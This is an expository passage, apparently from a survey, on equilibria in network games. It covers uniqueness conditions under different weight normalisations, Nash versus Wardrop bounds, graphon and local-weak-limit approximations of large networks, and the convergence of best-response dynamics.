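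If each agent's weights on its neighbours sum to one, a new neighbour dilutes the influence of the others, as when a pupil responds to the average effort of friends. The row-sum condition is then κ2 < κ1 for every N. The spectral norm can still grow with N. On a star, each outer agent gives the centre a weight of 1, so ‖G‖2 is √(N − 1), as on the directed star. If the weights placed on each agent also sum to one, the spectral norm cannot exceed 1. *A distributed algorithm for average aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Parise, Gentile and Lygeros, 2017) requires both sums to equal one.

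The third choice is to divide unit weights by N. Parise and Ozdaglar (2018) do this in *Graphon games* to compare populations of different sizes. In a large population, each agent then has little influence on any other, but the total influence on an agent linked to half the population is still twice that on an agent linked to a quarter. Every row and column total is below 1, so both norms are too, and κ2 < κ1 is again enough for uniqueness on any network.

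The table gives the largest strength for which the equilibrium is unique whatever the private benefits are, with N = 1,000 and no upper limit on effort. The values for substitutes with weights that sum to one come from the rescaled eigenvalue test of Bramoullé and colleagues.

| Network | Strategies | Unit weights | Weights sum to one | Weights divided by N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complements | 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 |
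| Complete | Substitutes | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Undirected star | Either | 0.032 | 1 | 32 |
| Dense random, p = 0.1 | Complements | 0.0099 | 1 | 9.9 |
| Dense random, p = 0.1 | Substitutes | 0.053 | 5.3 | 53 |

The limit for the star in the last column is high because dividing by N almost removes the influence of each outer agent's only neighbour. Similarly, on a ring of 1,000 agents with K = 0.4 and a_i = 1, everyone plays 0.9992, almost the same as without neighbours. Dividing by N is therefore informative mainly for dense networks, in which agents are linked to a substantial share of the population. These are also the networks for which it gives a useful limit as N goes to infinity.

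Under both rescalings, the limits on K for substitutes keep rising with N on the complete and dense random networks, but they stay fixed if the population consists of two equal groups with every possible link between them and none inside them. In that network, λmin is −N/2 with unit weights, −1 with weights that sum to one and −1/2 with weights divided by N, so the limits on K are 2/N, 1 and 2 respectively. Dividing by N removes the effect of random irregularities in the links, but it does not remove the effect of a division of the whole population.

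### Equilibria that shrink

Uniqueness can survive while the equilibrium itself fades away. On a complete network with unit weights, where substitutes of any strength below 1 have a single equilibrium, agents with the same private benefit a each play

a/(1 + K(N − 1)).

With K = 0.5 and a = 1, each agent's effort is 0.18 for 10 agents, 0.020 for 100 and 0.0020 for 1,000. Total effort rises only from 1.82 to 1.98 and then to 1.998, and never exceeds a/K = 2.

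This is a familiar result for Cournot competition between firms. In Bramoullé and colleagues' version, K is ½ when all firms sell the same product, and a is a monopolist's output. As firms enter, each one's output goes to zero, while total output approaches twice the monopoly level, where price equals the cost of production.

In large groups, small differences in private benefits can determine who contributes. Suppose K is still 0.5, and some agents have a private benefit of 1 while others have 0.9. If n agents of the first kind are the only contributors, they supply everyone else with an effective contribution of n/(n + 1). When n = 9, this equals the others' private benefit of 0.9, so the others contribute nothing. As the group grows, only the agents with the strongest motives stay active, and each of them contributes less.

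With weights that sum to one, by contrast, everyone plays a/(1 + K) at any N. Dividing unit weights by N gives almost the same strategy when N is large. Without that division, strategies shrink because the total influence on each agent grows with N. A uniqueness proof does not show this, so a modeller also needs to check the equilibrium itself when N is large.

### Agents who ignore their own share of the average

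In games with one common average, such as electricity pricing, each agent's own strategy enters the aggregate with weight 1/N. A household deciding whether to use more electricity may account for its own small effect on the price, or it may treat the average as fixed and ignore that effect.

The outcome is a Nash equilibrium if all agents take into account their own effect on the aggregate, and a *Wardrop equilibrium* if they all ignore it. The latter concept comes from the study of road traffic, where drivers treat congestion as given.

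Let the cost be x_i²/2 + (Kσ − a)x_i, where σ is the average strategy of all N agents. An agent who ignores its own share sets x_i + Kσ − a to zero. One who accounts for it adds (K/N)x_i to the left-hand side, because raising x_i also raises σ. The two equilibria are

- Wardrop: a/(1 + K) for everyone
- Nash: a/(1 + K + K/N) for everyone

With K = a = 1 and 100 agents, the Wardrop equilibrium is 0.5 and the Nash equilibrium is 0.4975. For complements without an upper limit on effort, uniqueness requires the strength of the interaction to be below 1 for Wardrop and below N/(N + 1) for Nash.

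*Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) bounds the difference for general costs. It assumes that every strategy has norm at most R and that a unit change in the average changes any agent's cost by at most L, where R and L do not depend on N.

Their first bound is that an agent at a Wardrop equilibrium can lower its cost by at most 2RL/N if it alone switches strategy. Switching could not help if the average stayed fixed. The switch moves the average by at most 2R/N, which changes the agent's cost by at most L times that amount.

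A small gain from switching does not imply that the two equilibria are close. For that, Paccagnan and colleagues require the game operator of either the Nash or the Wardrop problem to be strongly monotone with constant α. The distance between the two lists of strategies is then at most

L/(α√N).

The proof compares the two operators, which differ by at most L/N for each agent. Over all N agents, the length of their difference is therefore at most √N × L/N = L/√N. Adding the two variational inequalities, as in the uniqueness proof, shows that the distance between the solutions is at most L/(α√N).

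In the example, effort never needs to exceed 1, so R = L = α = 1 and the bound is 1/√N:

| N | Nash strategy | Wardrop strategy | Distance between the lists | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.316 |
| 100 | 0.4975 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.499975 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The bound is about four times the true value but shrinks at the same rate. The bound on incentives is much looser. With 100 agents it is 0.02, whereas the most an agent can gain by switching strategies is 0.000012.

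The distance bound goes to zero only if α√N grows without limit, which can fail when each agent's cost is linear in its own strategy for a fixed aggregate. Suppose each firm chooses an output x_i between 0 and 2 and earns (1 − σ)x_i, where σ is the average output. In the Nash equilibrium, every firm produces N/(N + 1). If firms ignore their effect on the price, any outputs that average 1 are an equilibrium, including one in which half the firms produce 2 and the rest produce nothing. With 100 firms, this equilibrium is at a distance of about 10 from the Nash equilibrium, and the distance grows with N. Here α is 1/N for the Nash operator and zero for the Wardrop operator, so α√N does not grow in either case.

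The averages still converge. For costs of the form p(σ)x_i, where the price p is strongly monotone with constant α, Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the two averages differ by at most √(2RL/(αN)). For the 100 firms, this bound is 0.28 and the actual difference is 0.0099. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) cites only one earlier bound on the distance between the equilibria, which applied to routing games and required the population to grow by adding copies of the same agents. The newer bounds allow every added agent to be different.

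All these bounds depend on each agent having a weight of 1/N in the average it responds to. In a sparse network, this weight need not shrink as the population grows. On a ring where each agent responds to the average of itself and its two neighbours, its own weight is always 1/3. With K = a = 1, agents who account for their own effect on the average play 3/7, or about 0.43, and those who ignore it play 0.5, regardless of the ring's size.

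## Equilibria in the limit of very large networks

Researchers can rarely record every link in a network of a million people. They may know how likely a person of one kind is to be linked to a person of another, or what the network looks like around a typical person. This information is enough to predict the equilibrium only if networks that share these features also have similar equilibria.

### How far the equilibrium moves when the game changes

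Let x be the equilibrium of a game whose operator F is strongly monotone with constant α. Let y be an equilibrium of a second game with the same strategy sets but a different operator F′. Adding their two variational inequalities, as in the uniqueness proof, and using strong monotonicity gives

α‖x − y‖² ≤ (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≤ (F′(y) − F(y))·(x − y),

and therefore

‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F′(y) − F(y)‖/α.

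The equilibrium moves by at most the change in marginal costs at y, divided by α. The second game need not be strongly monotone, and if it has several equilibria, the bound holds for each.

A subsidy of 0.1 to one agent changes one marginal cost by 0.1, so the equilibrium moves by at most 0.1/α. If the weight matrix changes from G to G′, the aggregates at y change by (G′ − G)y and the marginal costs by at most κ2 times as much. With α = κ1 − κ2‖G‖2, this gives

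‖x − y‖ ≤ κ2‖G′ − G‖2‖y‖/(κ1 − κ2‖G‖2).

On the three-agent line with complements of strength δ = 0.4, adding a link of weight 0.1 between the two end agents moves the equilibrium from (2.06, 2.65, 2.06) to (2.19, 2.75, 2.19). The distance between the two equilibria is 0.21, which is below the bound of 0.38.

We cannot yet use this bound to compare a network of 100 agents with one of 10,000, because their lists of strategies have different lengths. Distances between lists also tend to grow with N, since they add up the differences across all agents. A limit theory therefore needs a common space for networks of all sizes and a distance measured per agent.

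### Graphons and graphon games

A graphon provides such a space for dense networks. It places the agents at positions between 0 and 1 and assigns each pair of positions u and v a number W(u,v) between 0 and 1. This number is the strength of the link between the agents at u and v, or the probability that they are linked. For example, the constant graphon W = p describes a dense random network with link probability p.

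In a graphon game, there is one agent at every position. Agent u has the neighbour aggregate

z(u) = ∫ W(u,v) x(v) dv

and the cost J(x(u), z(u)). This corresponds to dividing the weights by N in a finite network. A single agent has no effect on any aggregate, so the Nash and Wardrop equilibria coincide.

The integral turns a function x into a function z, as a weight matrix turns a list of strategies into a list of aggregates. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax(W), is the most it can stretch a function when we measure size by the root mean square. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that a graphon game has exactly one equilibrium if

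κ1 − κ2λmax(W) > 0.

The proof uses the same contraction argument, with root-mean-square distances. Since λmax(W) is never above 1, κ2 < κ1 is enough for every graphon. The bound on how far the equilibrium moves also holds, with λmax(W) in place of ‖G‖2.

One of their examples is a street of homeowners who take more care of their houses when their neighbours do. The graphon is W(u,v) = min(u,v)(1 − max(u,v)), which is largest for close pairs near the middle of the street. Its largest eigenvalue is 1/π², so in the linear-quadratic game the condition allows δ up to π², about 9.87. With every private benefit equal to 1, the equilibrium has a simple formula:

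x(u) = cos(√δ(u − ½))/cos(√δ/2).

At δ = 3, the owners at the two ends play 1 and the owner in the middle plays 1.54. As δ approaches π², the denominator goes to zero and efforts grow without limit, so the condition cannot be relaxed in this game.

### Two communities

In another of their examples, three quarters of the agents belong to a blue community and one quarter to a red one. Two agents are linked with probability 0.8 if they have the same colour and 0.1 otherwise. Strategies are complements with δ = 0.8, and every private benefit is 1.

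In the graphon game, all agents of one colour have the same aggregate and so play the same strategy. Only two equations remain:

- x_blue = 1 + 0.8(0.8 × 0.75 x_blue + 0.1 × 0.25 x_red)
- x_red = 1 + 0.8(0.1 × 0.75 x_blue + 0.8 × 0.25 x_red)

The solution is 1.97 for blue agents and 1.33 for red ones. Blue agents do more because their larger community gives them more neighbours. The largest eigenvalue is 0.605, so the equilibrium is unique for δ up to 1.65.

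In a finite network, agents of the same colour exert different efforts because some have more links than others by chance. This typically shifts a blue agent's effort by about 0.14 in a network of 16 agents, 0.06 in one of 100 and 0.04 in one of 250. Parise and Ozdaglar sample networks of these three sizes and find that efforts cluster more closely around two levels as the networks grow.

### The error at a given population size

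We can compare a network of N agents with its limit graphon by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal parts and giving each agent one part. The weight matrix then becomes a graphon that is constant on each of N² squares, and the list of strategies becomes a function with N steps. The equilibria of the network game are exactly the step-function equilibria of the game on this graphon. The distance between the finite and the limit equilibrium therefore depends on the distance between this graphon and the limit graphon.

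Parise and Ozdaglar estimate that distance for networks drawn at random from W. They place N agents at random positions, number them in order of position and link each pair with the probability that W gives. They assume that all agents have the same cost function and the same bounded strategy set, that the uniqueness condition holds, and that W changes at a limited rate L, except perhaps for jumps between a finite number of blocks. If W has no jumps and N is large enough, the root-mean-square distance between the two equilibria is, with probability at least 1 − 2p, no more than

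C(2L d_N + √(4 log(2N/p)/N)), where d_N = 1/N + √(8 log(N/p)/N).

The factor C is κ2 s_max/(κ1 − κ2λmax(W)), and s_max is the largest feasible strategy. The bound shrinks roughly as √(log N/N).

The bound can be far too large to be useful. For the street with δ = 0.5, L is 2 and C is 1.05. With 10,000 homeowners and p = 0.05, the bound is 0.49. All efforts in the limit equilibrium lie between 1 and 1.07, so the bound is about seven times the whole effect of the network. The theorem establishes that the error vanishes and how fast, but simulation is a better guide to the error in a particular network.

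If W has jumps, as it does with communities, the bound shrinks only as the fourth root of log N/N. To see why in the two-community example, suppose chance makes 72 per cent of a sample blue instead of 75. The agents on 3 per cent of the interval are then red in the sample but blue in the graphon, and their efforts differ by about 0.64. This adds 0.64√0.03, or about 0.11, to the distance. The error in the blue share is of order 1/√N, so this contribution, which depends on its square root, is of order N^(−1/4). Someone who knows each agent's colour can avoid this mismatch and predict efforts with an error of order 1/√N.

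The agents may not know the network either. Suppose each knows only the graphon and its own position. In the linear-quadratic game, an agent's expected cost depends only on the expected value of its aggregate. If the aggregate divides by the number of other agents, N − 1, this expected value equals the aggregate in the graphon game. The graphon equilibrium is then an exact equilibrium of the game with limited information, even with ten agents. With other costs, it is only an approximate equilibrium, because the expected cost also depends on the spread of the aggregate.

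A planner can also target interventions using the graphon, without knowing the actual links. In an example with four equal communities and δ = 4, Parise and Ozdaglar find that spreading a budget equally over all agents raises average welfare by about 50 per cent. In large networks, targeting the agents with the most weight in the graphon's leading eigenfunction raises it by almost 75 per cent, about as much as using the leading eigenvector of the actual network.

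### Which equilibria are limits of finite games

These results concern games with a single equilibrium, a restriction that Otsuka (2025) drops in *Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games*. An equilibrium exists if strategy sets are convex and suitably compact, payoffs are continuous, and no agent prefers two extreme strategies to every mixture of them. Payoffs need not be differentiable or strictly concave, influence need not be symmetric, and a strategy may be an infinitely long list. In one of Otsuka's examples, each agent is indifferent among all effort levels in an interval of length 1, and the game has infinitely many equilibria.

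Otsuka also shows that a strategy profile is an equilibrium of a graphon game exactly when it is the limit of approximate equilibria of growing finite games. In an approximate equilibrium, all but a small share of the agents are within a small amount of their best payoff. Both the share and the amount must go to zero as the games grow.

A simple game shows why the finite equilibria may have to be approximate. Let every agent copy the population average (W = 1, δ = 1 and no private benefits), with efforts between 0 and 1. In the graphon game, any common effort is an equilibrium. In the finite game with weights 1/N on the other agents, the best response to a common effort of ½ is ½(N − 1)/N, slightly less than ½, and the only exact equilibrium is zero. But when everyone plays ½, an agent can lower its cost by at most 1/(8N²) by deviating, so ½ is still a limit of approximate equilibria. Otsuka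 does not settle whether every graphon equilibrium is the limit of exact equilibria for some choice of finite games.

This theorem requires a strong form of convergence, where the weight between almost every pair of positions approaches W(u,v). If links are either present or absent, every weight is 0 or 1, so the networks cannot converge in this sense to a graphon with the value ½. The theorem therefore covers weighted networks but not the random friendship networks of the two-community example.

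The *cut norm* avoids this problem. It measures the distance between two networks by the largest difference, over all pairs of groups of agents, in the total weight of the links between the two groups. In a large random network with p = ½, about half of the possible links between any two large groups exist, so the cut-norm distance to the constant graphon ½ is small.

*Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* uses the cut norm for games in which each strategy is a random process over time and the payoff may depend on the whole past. The uniqueness condition is the same as in the static game. Let W_N be the step graphon of the N-agent network, M an upper limit on the size of strategies, and e_N the distance between the private characteristics in the finite game and in the limit. For large N, the distance between the equilibria is at most

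(√8 κ2 M √‖W − W_N‖□ + ℓ e_N)/(κ1 − κ2λmax(W)),

where ‖·‖□ is the cut norm and ℓ limits how strongly private characteristics affect marginal payoffs. This is again a bound on how far the equilibrium moves, with one term for the network and one for private characteristics. It requires no smoothness of W and applies to any sequence of networks that converges in the cut norm.

The paper also covers networks that become sparser as they grow. It multiplies every link probability by a factor r_N and divides the sum of neighbours' strategies by r_N N instead of N. An agent then has on the order of r_N N links. The equilibria still converge if r_N N grows faster than log N, and the error includes a term of order √(log N/(r_N N)). With a million agents, this square root is about 0.12 if r_N N is 1,000 and about 1 if it is 14.

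### When each agent keeps a few neighbours

For a ring of N agents, the step graphon is nonzero on only 2N of its N² squares. Its cut norm is 2/N, so as N grows the ring converges to the graphon W = 0, in which no agent influences any other. Every sequence of networks with a bounded number of links per agent has the same limit.

These networks can behave very differently if agents respond to the average of their neighbours. For example, when δ is 0.8, a subsidy that raises one agent's private benefit by 1 raises each neighbour's effort by 0.83 on a long ring and by 1.43 in a collection of separate triangles, even though everyone has two neighbours in both networks. The graphon is zero in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

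*Local weak convergence* concerns the part of the network within r links of an agent chosen uniformly at random. A sequence of networks converges in this sense if, for every r, the probability of each possible neighbourhood converges as N grows. The limit is a random network with one marked agent, the root.

Rings converge to an infinite line. Square grids converge to the infinite grid, because the share of agents near the boundary goes to zero. Random regular networks converge to an infinite tree, because short loops become rare. If half the agents are on a ring and half are in triangles, the limit is a line with probability ½ and a triangle with probability ½.

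The local weak limit depends on how the root is chosen. In a finite tree that branches in two at every step, about half of the agents are leaves, so a root chosen uniformly at random is usually near the edge. The limit therefore describes the tree as seen from near its edge rather than from its centre.

### Influence fades with distance

*Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* combines this notion of convergence with the contraction condition κ2 < κ1, for agents who respond to the average of their neighbours. If agents respond to the sum instead, similar results hold when no agent has more than D neighbours and Dκ2 < κ1.

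Write q for κ2/κ1, and suppose no strategy exceeds M in size. Start with everyone at zero and let all agents best-respond k times. Two facts about the resulting strategies drive the whole analysis:

- Each is within Mq^k of the equilibrium strategy, because every round shrinks the error by a factor of q.
- Each depends only on the private characteristics of agents fewer than k links away, because information travels one link per round.

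If private characteristics are independent, the strategies of two agents at least 2k − 1 links apart are still independent after k rounds. Each agent's equilibrium strategy differs from its strategy after k rounds by at most Mq^k. The covariance between bounded, smooth functions of the two equilibrium strategies is therefore at most a constant times q^k, where k is half the distance between the agents, rounded up.

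On an infinite line with δ = 0.8, we can calculate exactly how influence decays with distance. A unit subsidy to one agent raises its own effort by 1.67, its neighbours' by 0.83 and that of agents two links away by 0.42, and the effect continues to halve with each further link. If private benefits are independent with equal variance, the correlation between two agents' efforts is 0.8 for neighbours, 0.125 at five links and 0.007 at ten. The factor q^k in the theorem is still 0.33 at ten links, so influence fades much faster here than the general bound guarantees.

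Because influence fades, we can approximate an agent's strategy from its surroundings alone. We keep only the agents within k links, treat everyone else as playing zero, and solve this smaller game. The error for the agent in the centre is at most 2Mq^k. On the line with private benefits of 1, all efforts are 5, so M can be 5. The bound guarantees an error below 0.05 only when k is at least 24, but k = 7 is actually enough, which means solving for 15 agents.

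Local calculation saves the most work on networks where neighbourhoods grow slowly, such as rings and grids. On a tree where everyone has four neighbours, more than a million agents are within twelve links of any agent. In a random regular network of a million agents with four neighbours each, a neighbourhood of that radius includes most of the population, and the bound still allows an error of 0.69 for M = 5 and q = 0.8.

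If we solve a separate local game around each agent and give that agent its strategy from the solution, the combined strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the whole network. The most any agent could gain by deviating is also proportional to q^k, provided payoffs don't change too fast with strategies.

We can find the equilibrium strategies inside a region exactly if we know those on its boundary. Agents inside the region have no neighbours beyond the boundary, so the rest of the network affects them only through the boundary strategies. On a ring, knowing the strategies of two agents is enough to find those of everyone between them, given their private characteristics.

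The same argument proves convergence. If the networks and their agents' private characteristics converge locally, so do the strategies after any fixed number k of rounds, since these depend only on a neighbourhood of fixed size. The remaining error is at most Mq^k whatever the size of the network, so the equilibria also converge. In a large network, the strategy of a randomly chosen agent therefore has approximately the same distribution as the root's strategy in the limit. The theorem assumes that all agents have the same bounded strategy set, and unlike the graphon results it gives no rate in terms of N.

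### An explicit dynamic game

Lacker and Soret (2020), in *A Case Study on Stochastic Games on Large Graphs*, study a dynamic game in which the difference between dense and sparse networks is easy to calculate. Each player steers a randomly moving position. Its cost has two parts: a cost for the effort of steering, and c/2 times the squared distance between its position and the average position of its neighbours at the final time T.

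They solve the game on *transitive* networks, which look the same from every player's position. The solution depends only on c, T, the amount of random movement, the starting positions and the eigenvalues of the matrix that averages over neighbours. On dense networks, almost all of these eigenvalues approach zero, and the players behave as if each responded to the population average, which is the *mean-field* limit. On sparse networks, the eigenvalues stay spread out and the mean-field limit is wrong.

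With c = T = 1, random movement of variance 1 per unit of time, and a common starting point of zero, the formulas give a variance of 0.50 for a player's final position in a large dense network and 0.59 on a long ring. The variance is larger on the ring because a player there tries to stay close to just two others, whose average itself moves at random.

Each player's cost involves only its neighbours, but in equilibrium it reacts to the positions of everyone in the network because it expects its neighbours to follow their own neighbours, and so on. Lacker and Soret show that the correlation between two players' positions still falls to zero as the distance between them grows. Large populations therefore behave predictably in both dense and sparse networks. Players become nearly independent in dense networks because each has many neighbours, and in sparse ones because most pairs are far apart.

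Lacker and Soret could not describe the sparse limit directly as a game with infinitely many players. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* does so for a broad class of games, but with a different notion of equilibrium. There, an agent considering a deviation takes the others' whole courses of action as given, whereas in Lacker and Soret's game it takes their rules for choosing actions as given, so the others react when it deviates. Results for one kind of equilibrium need not hold for the other.

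### A potential for infinite networks

Potential functions run into a difficulty in infinite networks, because a sum over infinitely many agents is usually infinite. Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Potential Games on Unimodular Random Graphs*, define the potential through a randomly chosen agent instead. For a finite linear-quadratic game, dividing the usual potential by N gives the average over agents of

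x_i²/2 − a_i x_i + ½K x_i z_i,

with the factor ½ because each link appears once from either end. An average of this kind stays finite in an infinite network.

The argument uses the *mass-transport principle*, which holds for all local weak limits. By this principle, if every agent sends some amount to others according to a rule that depends only on the network, the root sends as much on average as it receives. This holds in a finite network because the total sent equals the total received and the root is a random agent. Neuman and Tuschmann use the principle to show that the slope of the average potential matches the marginal cost of the root. As in finite games, a minimum of the potential is then an equilibrium if each agent's cost is convex in its own action, and every equilibrium is a minimum if the potential is convex.

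The method assumes that agents whose surroundings look identical choose the same action. On an infinite line with equal private benefits, this reduces the strategies of infinitely many agents to one number. But the assumption excludes some equilibria. With unit weights, substitutes of strength K = 0.8 and a_i = 1, the only equilibrium of this form is for everyone to play 0.38. Alternating between 1 and 0 is also an equilibrium, and its potential per agent is −0.25, compared with −0.19 when everyone plays 0.38. Past the uniqueness threshold, the agent-by-agent description in the limit can therefore omit the equilibria in which similar agents divide into contributors and free-riders.

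### What each limit requires

| Approach | Links per agent | Main condition | Information about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphon, Parise and Ozdaglar | A fixed share of the population | κ2λmax(W) < κ1 | W and each agent's position |
| Graphon with rescaled weights, *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* | Growing faster than log N | κ2 < κ1 | W and each agent's position |
| Local weak limit, *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* | Finite in the limit | κ2 < κ1, with averages over neighbours | Surroundings of a random agent |
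| Eigenvalue distribution, Lacker and Soret | Few or many, equal for all agents | One quadratic cost function | Eigenvalues of the averaging matrix |
| Average potential, Neuman and Tuschmann | Below a fixed limit | A potential and convex own costs | Surroundings of a random agent |

Neither a graphon nor a local weak limit captures the structure of a large star network, in which one central agent is linked to all the others. The star has about two links per agent on average, so its graphon is zero. Every outer agent is two links from all the other outer agents, so its neighbourhood grows with the network and does not converge to a finite one. Payment systems built around one clearing house and online networks dominated by a few celebrities have similar hubs.

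The equilibrium on a star network can still be simple. If agents respond to the average of their neighbours' efforts with δ = 0.8, raising the centre's private benefit by 1 raises every outer agent's effort by 0.8/0.36, or about 2.2, whatever the population size. Because all outer agents respond to the same centre, their efforts do not become independent as N grows.

Networks shaped by geography can fall between the two limits. Suppose each household on a ring road responds to the average of its nearest √N households. The number of neighbours grows without limit, so there is no local weak limit with finite neighbourhoods. Although this number grows faster than log N, the links join positions that get closer together as N grows, so the rescaled weights concentrate near u = v instead of approaching a bounded graphon.

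Apart from Otsuka's theorem, the convergence results here also assume undirected networks, so they do not cover networks in which some people follow others who never respond to them.

A real network may also be too small for either limit's error bound to be useful. In a school of 1,000 pupils with 30 friends each, √(log N/30) is 0.48, too large for the graphon bound to be very informative. If friends had few friends in common, nearly the whole school would be within two links of any pupil, so a local calculation would save little work. Either limit may still predict the pupils' efforts well, but the only way to find out is to solve the game on the actual network or on simulated ones like it.

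## How agents reach the equilibrium

In the simplest account, agents observe their neighbours' strategies, play a best response, and repeat. Whether this process reaches an equilibrium depends on both the game and the order in which agents move, and it can fail even when the equilibrium is unique.

### Three versions of best-response play

Parise and Ozdaglar compare three versions:

- In continuous play, every agent drifts towards its best response at a speed equal to its distance from it: dx_i/dt = B_i(z_i) − x_i.
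- In sequential play, agents take turns in a fixed order. Each switches fully to its best response to the others' current strategies.
- In simultaneous play, all agents switch at once to their best responses to the previous round.

| Condition | Continuous | Sequential | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm, row-sum or P_Υ condition | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| Strongly convex potential | Converges | Converges | May cycle |
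| Strong monotonicity, with costs quadratic in the agent's own strategy | Converges | May cycle | May cycle |

Each row has its own proof. Under the P_Υ condition, which the two norm conditions imply, the joint best response is a contraction when each agent's distance from equilibrium is measured in a suitable unit. Each time all agents update simultaneously, the largest of these distances falls to at most q times its previous value, for some fixed q < 1.

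The other two versions follow from the same fact. In sequential play, an agent that has just moved has an error of at most q times the largest error before its move, so once every agent has moved, the largest error is at most q times what it was before the round. The order of moves does not matter, and Parise and Ozdaglar note that the result extends to random updates based on outdated information. In continuous play, the agent with the largest error moves towards the equilibrium, because its best response is always closer to the equilibrium than its current strategy. After time t, the largest error is at most e^(−(1−q)t) times its initial value.

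The number of rounds therefore depends on q and not directly on N. If agents respond to the average of their neighbours' strategies with strength 0.8, then q = 0.8. Since 0.8³¹ is 0.00099, 31 rounds reduce the largest error a thousandfold, whether there are ten agents or ten million. If q is 0.99, the same reduction takes 688 rounds. The total work still grows with the network, because each round requires passing one number along every link.

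### A unique equilibrium that simultaneous play misses

The earlier example has ten fully linked agents with substitutes of strength K = 0.5 and a_i = 1. In its unique equilibrium, everyone plays about 0.18.

Suppose all agents start at 0 and move simultaneously. Each agent sees no effort from its neighbours and plays 1. Each then sees a total of 9, so its best response would be 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, but effort cannot be negative and it plays 0. The agents keep alternating between 0 and 1 forever. Parise and Ozdaglar give the same example with four agents.

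Starting near the equilibrium does not prevent the cycle. If all agents start at 0.19, they play 0.145, 0.35, 0, 1 and 0 in the next five rounds, and then continue to alternate between 0 and 1. When all agents are off the equilibrium by the same amount, that error changes sign and grows by a factor of K(N − 1) = 4.5 each round until they hit the lower limit.

Uniqueness for substitutes depends on the lowest eigenvalue of G, which here is −1. Simultaneous play fails to reach the equilibrium because of the highest eigenvalue, which is 9. All agents overreact together because each moves before seeing the others' adjustments. When everyone is active in equilibrium on a symmetric network, simultaneous play returns to it after every small disturbance only if the spectral-norm condition, K‖G‖2 < 1, holds. With substitutes, the equilibrium can therefore be unique under the weaker lowest-eigenvalue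 condition without being stable under simultaneous play.

Sequential play reaches the equilibrium because the game has a potential U. When one agent best-responds, it also minimises U with respect to its own strategy, so U falls with every turn until the agents reach the minimum. In continuous play, the strategies x change at rate d = B(x) − x, the gap between the agents' best responses and their current strategies. Parise and Ozdaglar show that F(x)·d ≤ −κ1‖d‖². Since F is the gradient of U, U falls at a rate of at least κ1‖d‖².

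This argument fails when agents move simultaneously. If all ten agents start at 0, any one agent who moves to 1 alone lowers U by 0.5, but if all ten move to 1 together, U rises from 0 to 17.5.

### Moving part of the way

Agents can also move simultaneously but cover only a fraction τ of the distance to their best responses:

new x_i = (1 − τ)x_i + τB_i(z_i).

Near an equilibrium with everyone active, each eigenvector of G describes a pattern of errors, and a round multiplies the pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − τ(1 + Kλ). This factor must lie between −1 and 1 for every pattern. If the lowest-eigenvalue condition holds, the upper bound is automatic, and the lower one requires

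τ < 2/(1 + Kλmax(G)).

On the complete network this is 2/(1 + K(N − 1)), or 0.36 for the ten agents. If they all start at zero and τ = 0.3, every agent plays 0.3, then 0.21, 0.164, 0.194, and so on towards 0.18. With τ = 0.4, they keep oscillating between about 0.14 and 0.23.

The same limit on τ works from any starting point, even if some agents' strategies reach zero along the way, provided τ is at most 1. A partial step changes U by τF(x)·d + ½τ²d·(I + KG)d. The first term is at most −τ‖d‖² and the second is at most ½τ²(1 + Kλmax)‖d‖², so U falls in every round.

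With unit weights, the total influence on each agent grows with N, so the step has to shrink as the population grows. When K = 0.5, the step must be below 0.040 for 100 agents and below 0.004 for 1,000. An agent who doesn't know the population size can't tell which steps are small enough. If agents respond to the average of their neighbours' strategies instead, λmax is 1 and any step below 2/(1 + K) works for any population size.

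A small step size τ also slows convergence. Errors that sum to zero across the agents correspond to eigenvalue −1 and shrink by only a fraction τ(1 − K) per round. With the best fixed step, 2/(2 + K(N − 2)), the number of rounds needed to converge grows in proportion to N.

Taking turns in a fixed order turns out to be much worse. On the complete network, subtracting one agent's best response from the next agent's shows that each agent's new strategy is

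(1 − K) × (the strategy just chosen by the agent before it) + K × (its own old strategy).

With K = 0.5, each agent moves halfway from its old strategy to its predecessor's new one. Differences between agents far apart in the order fade very slowly, and the number of passes needed grows as N².

Choosing the next agent at random removes the problem. As long as no agent is at a limit, agent i's move lowers U by ½F_i², which averages ‖F‖²/(2N) over all agents. Strong convexity makes ‖F‖² at least 2(1 − K) times the excess of U over its minimum. Each move therefore multiplies the expected excess by at most 1 − (1 − K)/N, and N moves multiply it by at most about e^(−(1−K)). This bound hardly depends on N, and the excess actually falls somewhat faster.

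The table shows how many rounds it takes, in the long run, to make the error a thousand times smaller. In sequential play, a round is N moves. When the order is random, the error is the root mean square over all possible orders.

| Game and procedure | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' average, strength 0.8, simultaneous | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Complete network, K = 0.5, simultaneous with full steps | Never | Never | Never |
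| The same, with the best partial step | 38 | 349 | 3,458 |
| The same, one at a time in fixed order | 29 | about 1,800 | about 175,000 |
| The same, one at a time in random order | about 20 | about 21 | about 21 |

So a proof that sequential play converges can be close to useless in a large population if the order is fixed.

### Games without a potential

When influence is not symmetric, there may be no potential to fall. Parise and Ozdaglar use another function for games in which each agent's cost is quadratic in its own strategy plus f_i(z_i)x_i. If the quadratic part is x_i²/2, the function is

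V(x) = F(x)·(x − B(x)) − ½‖x − B(x)‖².

Multiplying out the expression for V shows that it is the sum of the cost reductions each agent could achieve by switching to its best response while the others keep their strategies. V is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If F is strongly monotone with constant α, V falls at a rate of at least α‖d‖² along every path of continuous play. This makes V a Lyapunov function, so the agents converge to the equilibrium from any starting point.

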